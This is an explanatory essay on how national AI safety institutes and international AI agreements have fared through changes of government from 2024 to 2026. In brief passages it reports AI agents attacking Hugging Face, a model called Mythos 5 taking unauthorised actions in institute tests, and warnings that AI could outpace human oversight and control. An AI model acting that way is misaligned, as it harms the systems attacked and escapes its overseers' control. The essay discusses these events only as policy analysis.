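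Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, set out the government's plans in a 2023 policy paper. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity". Ministers presented the paper to Parliament but did not ask it to pass a law, so they could start quickly and any later minister could quickly rename, move or close the institute.

### Labour's promised law

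Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, kept the institute and said in November 2024 that he would legislate to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

No such bill had appeared by December 2026. A minister who was asked in May 2026 whether voluntary commitments were enough pointed to existing regulation of AI at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring service. Ministers may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration, which opposed new rules for American developers, or to avoid discouraging AI companies from investing in Britain.

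Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that the case for a law has strengthened since the election. In 2024 it relied heavily on what AI might one day do. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, and the chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event. In September, after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, MPs asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough, according to a letter published by UK Parliament.

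The institute lost a chance of more independence when Labour failed to legislate, but it continued testing. Under Starmer it examined some of the world's most restricted models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that very few other organisations had been able to examine both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### From safety to security

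Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Excluding bias was a loss for people who worry about unfair treatment by AI, since few other public bodies had comparable technical staff. It also removed the subject most likely to cause a political argument about whose views a model should reflect. Kyle could present the remaining work as protection against criminals and hostile states, which is easier to defend to voters of any party.

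The new name changed the institute's public purpose more than its research, and most of the work on catastrophic risk continued. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Kyle wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore it. The institute's December 2025 report still covered loss of control, as well as political persuasion, which might seem to belong to the old remit.

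### Money and staff

The institute receives about eight times as much a year as the US centre. Burnham's Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The announcement does not give the institute's share, so the figure does not show how fast its testing can grow.

The British institute has changed leaders several times. In early 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to *AI Security Institute*, an online encyclopedia article. By September the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI. His appointment under a Labour government suggests that ministers valued his experience above his political background.

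### Burnham's first months

Burnham took office in July 2026, promising major reform. The Carnegie Endowment expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a more difficult international situation. He soon had to deal with AI because of the dispute over British access to American models.

In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. The change of prime minister may have contributed to the delay. No statute requires the institute to report to MPs, so they depend on ministers and staff to make time for them.

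Later that month the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped back. She had also been working full-time as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. Leung became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government planned to appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course".

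The announcement does not describe the AI Taskforce's work or list its other members. It is separate from the 2023 taskforce, which had long since become the institute. The government could still draw on Leung's knowledge through her new roles, but it lost a full-time adviser who knew the developers well just as the dispute with the White House was becoming public.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

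In the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned Burnham about the growing use of AI to develop AI. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and on 30 November he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of House of Commons committees. Byrne (2026), the Labour MP who questioned him on the subject, includes the committee's transcript in the post *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

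In the first passage, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned that current safety techniques might not be adequate for much more capable systems.

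The institute had measured the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself, presumably by the time a person would need. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. The length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months (2^(12/8)), and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five (2^(12/5)). These figures are good evidence of rapid progress in hacking, but they do not show how close AI is to doing research without people.

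Burnham went somewhat further than the passages he read when he told MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the institute, but in the transcript they are Burnham's own. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, says that progress could slow down as well as speed up, and that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

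Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The count depends on victims recognising that an attacker used AI, so growing awareness may explain part of the increase.

The government responded with the four principles that Burnham wants in the Manchester Compact: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI for good. He told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the companies. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked developers to work with the institute. None of these measures gives it a legal right to test a model.

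Liam Byrne asked whether the developers would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence from an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that people at the companies, including Anthropic, had told him they were worried about the pace of progress and that governments needed to intervene. He did not name a company that had agreed to all four principles.

The letter shows that the institute can give ministers an alarming assessment and have the public read it. It is weaker evidence of independence than a report that embarrassed the government would be, because Burnham wanted to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and the warning helped his case. But the institute has repeatedly published findings that developers might have preferred to keep quiet, such as the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in the institute's August tests.

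### Canada

Justin Trudeau's government launched Canada's institute in November 2024 as part of the federal innovation ministry. The institute runs some of its research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a Canadian organisation that funds university scientists. It started with C$50 million over five years. Trudeau's proposed AI law died when his government suspended Parliament in January 2025.

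Mark Carney, from the same party, became prime minister that March. He appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who emphasized the economic benefits of AI more and regulation less. The institute kept its name and continued to take part in international tests. In October 2026 Canada agreed to share sensitive AI security reports with Britain, so Carney's government appears to have found a use for this kind of work. It is unclear whether the government has added to the original C$50 million, or how much of that money remains.

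### Japan

Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Fumio Kishida's government set up the institute in February 2024. Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Kishida as prime minister in October 2024, and Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba in October 2025. All three came from the Liberal Democratic Party.

Under Ishiba, Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI research and use. The law created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and set no fines for developers. In December 2025, Takaichi's government adopted the first national plan under that law. The plan included measures to strengthen the AI safety institute. Japan had originally intended the institute to do no research of its own, so a larger technical role would be a significant change. There is little evidence yet on how much extra money or how many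 extra staff the institute has received.

### South Korea

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. Within weeks, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and parliament impeached him. Twelve days after the impeachment vote, members of both main parties passed the AI Basic Act, which allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. The Act took effect in January 2026.

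That law gives the Korean institute a stronger legal basis than its British or American counterpart, though the law permits an institute rather than requiring one. Lee Jae-myung, from the party that had opposed Yoon, won the presidency in June 2025. He made becoming one of the world's three leading AI powers a national goal.

Lee did not close his predecessor's institute, and the International Network met in Seoul in July 2026, but these facts are little evidence of the institute's own work. It is unclear what its current budget is, or whether Lee's economic programme has brought it more researchers or drawn attention away from safety.

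### Why none of them closed

Five countries had seven changes of government between July 2024 and July 2026. A different party took power in Britain, the United States and South Korea, while the other four changes brought in a new leader from the same party. Every institute survived, although the American one later lost its permanent director and stopped publishing assessments of particular models.

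Several explanations for survival fit at least some of these cases.

| Explanation | Britain | United States | Canada | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party support | Labour kept a Conservative creation | Bills from both parties, but no law | Same party stayed in power | Same party stayed in power | Both main parties backed the law |
| Existing host | Ministry | Standards agency | Ministry | Public technology agency | State research laboratory |
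| Value to security agencies | High | High | Some | Little public evidence | Little public evidence |
| Small cost | About eight times the US budget | $10 million a year | About C$10 million a year | Unclear | Unclear |
| Scarce expertise | Large technical team | Small team, wide experience of testing | Partly at outside research bodies | Little at first | Shared with a large laboratory |

Cross-party support is most convincing as an explanation in Britain. Burnham gave Sunak credit for creating the institute and called it a "global asset". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says that in September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about reports that a developer had withheld a model from the institute. So at least one opposition leader was attacking a loss of access rather than the institute. But in the United States, support from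 both parties produced neither a statute nor protection from the White House. The explanation cannot be tested in Canada or Japan, since neither has had a new governing party since its institute opened.

All five institutes belong to a larger public body. A host can keep an institute going when a new leader cancels the policy that created it, as NIST did after Trump revoked Biden's order. It also provides offices, payroll and managers that a new organisation would otherwise have to arrange itself. But a host protects an institute much less from interference. The White House gained more control over the American centre while it was still formally part of NIST.

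Security agencies give an institute powerful customers. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer in March 2026 that the country's institute worked with the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). National security concerns also helped revive official interest in the American centre after Mythos. But the same interest can bring secrecy and political control, as it did in Washington. The Japanese and Korean institutes have survived without much visible demand from intelligence agencies, so such support does not seem necessary.

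Where budgets are known, they are consistent with the idea that institutes survived because they cost little. Closing the American or Canadian institute would save very little money and might look careless after a serious incident. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because none of these governments has run an expensive institute and then had to decide whether to keep it. A small budget can also weaken an institute without a formal cut if its work grows but its funding does not, as happened at the American centre.

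Expertise explains the British case better than the Japanese one. After UK AISI tested Mythos in April 2026, many foreign governments wanted to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Burnham can now offer that knowledge to the G20. Japan's institute had done much less technical work when Kishida left office in 2024, but his successor kept it. New leaders may need little reason to keep an institute but a much better one to enlarge it.

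Rapid progress in AI could explain why the institutes survived in all five countries. Each leader took office while models were becoming more capable and more people were worried about them. Even a government that wanted to promote AI had reason to know what the new models could do. If progress had stalled, some leaders might have decided their institutes were unnecessary.

Seven survivals are too few to show that institutes are safe from closure. If each change of government had independently carried a one-in-four chance of closing the institute, the institutes would still have survived all seven about 13% of the time (0.75⁷). For the three changes of party alone, the figure is 42%. The changes were not fully independent, because governments copied one another and responded to the same models. And since no institute closed, there is no closure to compare with the survivals, which makes it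 hard to tell which of the possible protections mattered.

### How quickly Britain could lose its advantage

Britain's institute may be more fragile than its record suggests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but this work depends on developers' goodwill and specialist staff. A minister could lose both without closing the institute, for example by freezing pay, moving researchers to other government projects or quarrelling with a developer.

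Early access to new models helps the institute attract researchers despite its lower pay, so it could also lose staff if it lost that access. With fewer specialists, the institute would have less to offer developers, who might then share less. A statute that secured the institute's existence and its right of access to models could not make experienced people stay.

The events of 2026 are somewhat reassuring. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, weeks after Leung stepped back as chief technology officer and after a change of director earlier in the year. It has also built some of its staff's knowledge into tools that remain when they leave, including the Inspect software and its practice networks. Personal relationships may even have helped repair the damage in the autumn, when Narayan lobbied for access to be restored. But the institute has mostly lost leaders one at a time, so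 its record does not show how it would cope if a whole research team left for industry.

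## What happens to international agreements when governments change

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, which freed developers from a duty to report test results. But he has never formally withdrawn the United States from the Bletchley Declaration, which Biden's government endorsed. The declaration created no enforceable duties, so withdrawing would have annoyed allies without releasing anyone from an obligation. Most voluntary agreements have no procedure for withdrawal, but a new government that dislikes one can leave it in place and stop using it.

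### Four outcomes

A new government can renew an inherited agreement, neglect it, reinterpret it or openly refuse it.

| Outcome | What the government does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Endorses the agreement again and does new work under it | Money, staff, deadlines or reports that date from after the change |
| Neglect | Leaves the agreement in place but stops using it | Missed deadlines, and silence at meetings where the subject came up |
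| Reinterpretation | Keeps the agreement but gives it a different purpose | New wording, new priorities or different officials in charge |
| Open refusal | Declines to sign, votes against or withdraws | A missing signature or a public statement, preferably with reasons |

Neglect is the hardest to prove, since officials may leave an agreement unmentioned simply because nobody disputes it. Counting mentions can also mislead. Digital commitments made up 47% of what G7 leaders promised at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and a smaller share at Evian, France, in 2026. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) attributes the fall largely to the number of other commitments and the crises that dominated the meeting. A better test is whether anyone did a task that fell due.

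### The refusal in Paris

Britain and the United States, which had both announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, had changed governments by the third AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Keir Starmer had been in office for seven months and Donald Trump for three weeks. About 60 countries signed the summit statement, but Britain and the United States did not.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The Trump administration gave fuller reasons five months later in its AI Action Plan, objecting that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party had growing influence over them. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration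 preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology. Biden's government had endorsed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, so the change of president is the most likely explanation for the American refusal.

Britain gave different reasons. Starmer's spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Some critics suspected that Starmer was following Washington. In November 2026 his successor, Andy Burnham, signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, which covers cyberattacks and loss of control. The United States did not sign it. Britain's decision to sign is consistent with the reasons it gave in 2025, but a different prime minister made it, so it does not establish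 Starmer's motive.

Policy can also change without a change of government. As president of France, Emmanuel Macron hosted a 2025 summit that focused more on innovation and investment than the Bletchley summit had, then called a meeting specifically on safety in November 2026. Between the two events, models had become much more capable and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### The summit in New Delhi

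On 20 February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates at India's AI Impact Summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's declaration, as did Britain, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration was easy to accept because it consisted mainly of broad aims and voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. The United States therefore objected to giving international bodies authority over AI, but not to every joint text.

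In New Delhi, developers separately agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs, and to improve tests of models in more languages and settings. These promises are useful, but they do not require a company to hold back a dangerous model. In Seoul, companies had promised to hold back a model if its risks exceeded their own thresholds. The New Delhi promises did not cancel the ones from Seoul, and the summit's organisers did not set a new deadline for the companies that had missed the old one.

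The summit series continued, but its name also changed as hosts reinterpreted its purpose. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Each host could choose a new subject without asking earlier participants to give up anything they had signed.

### Did the Hiroshima process keep American support?

At least five of the seven G7 leaders who adopted the Hiroshima Code in October 2023 had left office by the summer of 2026. Three kinds of evidence are relevant to whether the United States still supported the code.

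The Trump administration accepted the G7 ministerial declaration of 29 May 2026, which commended the revised OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code and recognised it as "a key multi-stakeholder platform" (G7, 2026). The ministers also planned new talks with the OECD and members of the International Network on making risk assessments easier to compare. The United States was among the seven countries that agreed the declaration after months of negotiation, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026).

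Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* attributes the declaration's modest ambitions on sustainable data centres to US concerns. If the administration could weaken that part, it could probably have weakened the passage on the Hiroshima process too.

The wording did change, however. The G7 promoted "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in 2023, but its ministers wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI in 2026 and called for a "pro-innovation approach" to risk. They named cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons as dangers but left out loss of control, although the Hiroshima Code asks developers to consider whether a model could copy itself. It is not publicly known which government asked for the changes. The changes resemble the shift from "safety" to "security" or "standards" in the names of the British and American institutes.

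Company reports are weaker evidence of government support, because companies can report to reassure customers or foreign regulators, whatever the White House's position. American participation held steady, with as many US organisations reporting to the OECD in the first eleven months of 2026 as in 2025. The ministers praised "significantly broader private sector engagement", but the growth in reporting came from France.

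The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), issued at Evian on 17 June, does not mention the Hiroshima process or what developers should do. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate", and encouraged their cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The omission is a poor basis for concluding that the leaders had dropped the Hiroshima process, because the statement was one of nine from the summit, by the G7 Research Group's count, and the ministers had commended the reporting framework only 19 days earlier.

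The evidence suggests that ministers have renewed their commitments, with some reinterpretation. Trump himself has shown no comparable sign of interest. When the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, American officials will have to decide how much time to give the Hiroshima process, and any neglect of it would be easier to see.

Japan is a second source of support for the process. It has had two new prime ministers since Fumio Kishida launched the Friends Group, but in March 2026 it still announced an action plan for the year. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, highlights that the G7 welcomed the plan and new members from developing countries.

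### Evian and the "trusted partners"

Access to models mattered more at the Evian summit than codes of conduct did. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that, three days before the summit, the US government's block on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had forced Anthropic to suspend both models for every customer. Euronews (2026) reported that Western allies realised they could lose the most advanced American technology at a moment's notice.

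G7 leaders at Evian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced US models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Macron said he expected progress within weeks. Trump's executive order of 2 June also uses the phrase "trusted partners", but for organisations that receive a model before its general release rather than for allied countries and their governments.

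Later events give little sign that the scheme protected anyone. If it was operating by September, it did not stop the White House from asking developers to withhold new models from the institute of one of America's closest allies.

The other governments had already begun to hedge against depending on the United States. Before the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the loss of Anthropic's models by calling for his country to "build out and diversify". Canada had also announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. France invited the heads of smaller developers from across the G7 to lunch alongside those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bitter thinks the other members intend to cooperate with the United States while reducing their dependence on it. They may not be able to do both for long, because an ally that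 builds its own models has less need of American permission and therefore less reason to accept American terms.

### The United Nations

The American position at the UN changed quickly after the 2024 election. In December 2024, the Biden administration convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI; Britain had convened the first in July 2023 (Security Council Report, 2025). In September 2025, Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The next day, the General Assembly opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

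In September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland.

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," rejecting the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down.

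The four invited speakers agreed that someone should report AI incidents across borders, but they had different remedies, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for warning governments about new vulnerabilities.
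- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share complete records of what their agents did. He warned against concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and countries.

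The governments disagreed more. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that France's foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Russia's representative said each state should decide its own controls, and that talks should be held between governments and proceed by consensus. Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so binding rules from the Council look very unlikely.

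Yet the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. So although the United States has refused global governance, it is still open to deals with a rival when it can negotiate the terms directly. This is only partly reassuring for other countries, because they have no say in such a deal and might not learn of an incident that the two powers report to each other.

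### Does a secretariat make an agreement last?

The G7 has no secretariat, a permanent staff that looks after an agreement between meetings, but the OECD does that work for the Hiroshima Code. Its employees collect reports, publish them and revise the questionnaire, and they can continue while a new government is still deciding its position. By contrast, a promise made at a summit depends on the next host. The Seoul Commitments set the Paris summit as a deadline, but no organisation was responsible for checking whether companies met it, so outside groups such as METR and the Midas Project tracked which ones did.

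| Agreement or process | Who looks after it | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | OECD, with each year's G7 presidency | G7 ministers renewed it, with changes in emphasis |
| Seoul Commitments | Nobody permanent | Several companies missed the deadline, but governments still cite the text |
| AI summit series | Each host in turn | It continued with new subjects |
| International Network | Britain coordinates, without a common budget | Members changed its name and the United States stayed |
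| UN talks on AI | UN staff | They expanded, and the United States rejected any move towards global governance |

The Hiroshima Code is the best evidence that a secretariat helps an agreement survive a change of government, and the OECD's older AI Principles also support this. The United States backed the Principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and agreed to an update in 2024 under Biden. But both agreements may have lasted because they require little of governments that already favour voluntary rules, in which case the OECD's staff mattered less than they seem to.

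A change of government does not always end a country's participation in a voluntary agreement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had met only once before Trump returned to office, and nothing obliged its members to stay. The United States remained a member under the new administration, though it missed one joint exercise. The network is useful to American testers because comparing methods with other institutes helps them find their own mistakes.

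An agreement can outlast the government that hosted it when others adopt its content, even if nobody manages the original text. The Seoul Commitments are one example. In the November 2026 declaration that the Dutch government published, the signatories named them and the Hiroshima process among the earlier work that their declaration built on. By then, California had also turned part of what companies promised in Seoul into law.

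A large secretariat also cannot stop a government from leaving. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has a permanent staff and adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The United States rejoined the agency under Biden in 2023, but Trump announced in 2025 that the country would leave again at the end of 2026.

These few cases suggest that a secretariat mainly protects against neglect, because someone still sends out the questionnaire when ministers lose interest. It offers much less protection against a government that openly refuses to take part, and none against members who agree to change an agreement's purpose. A secretariat can also keep a procedure going after it has lost much of its substance. For example, the OECD could publish more reports every year without learning whether any developer had become more careful.

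### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham needs a forum for his proposed Manchester Compact. He promised in his speech to the General Assembly in September 2026 to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. He wanted common principles and standards that would provide "the transparency and access we need" (translated from B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). According to NTB's *Burnham*, he offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its alliance with the United States, its ties to the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil.

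The British government is putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for this order is that most frontier developers are foreign, and a common standard would spare them from meeting different rules in each country. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so if Trump refuses, Britain could be left without either the agreement or a law.

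Trump may object more to the forum than to the content. In the September 2026 Joint Commitment he asked American companies to hire outside auditors, which overlaps with the independent safety checks that Burnham wants. He also let the United States endorse the loose declaration in New Delhi. The United States would be more likely to support a compact in which each country arranges its own checks than one that gives the task to an international body, but the results of national checks would be harder to compare.

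The G20, like the G7, has no permanent secretariat, and its presidency changes every year. Britain could ask the OECD to follow up the compact. The G20 has relied on the OECD before, basing its own AI principles on the OECD's in 2019. But China, India and Russia are not OECD members and might not want it to judge their companies. The International Network has more technical knowledge, but it would need money and staff, and none of those three countries belongs to it either. If Britain doesn't give anyone the job, it will fall to South Korea, which is due to hold the presidency in 2028.
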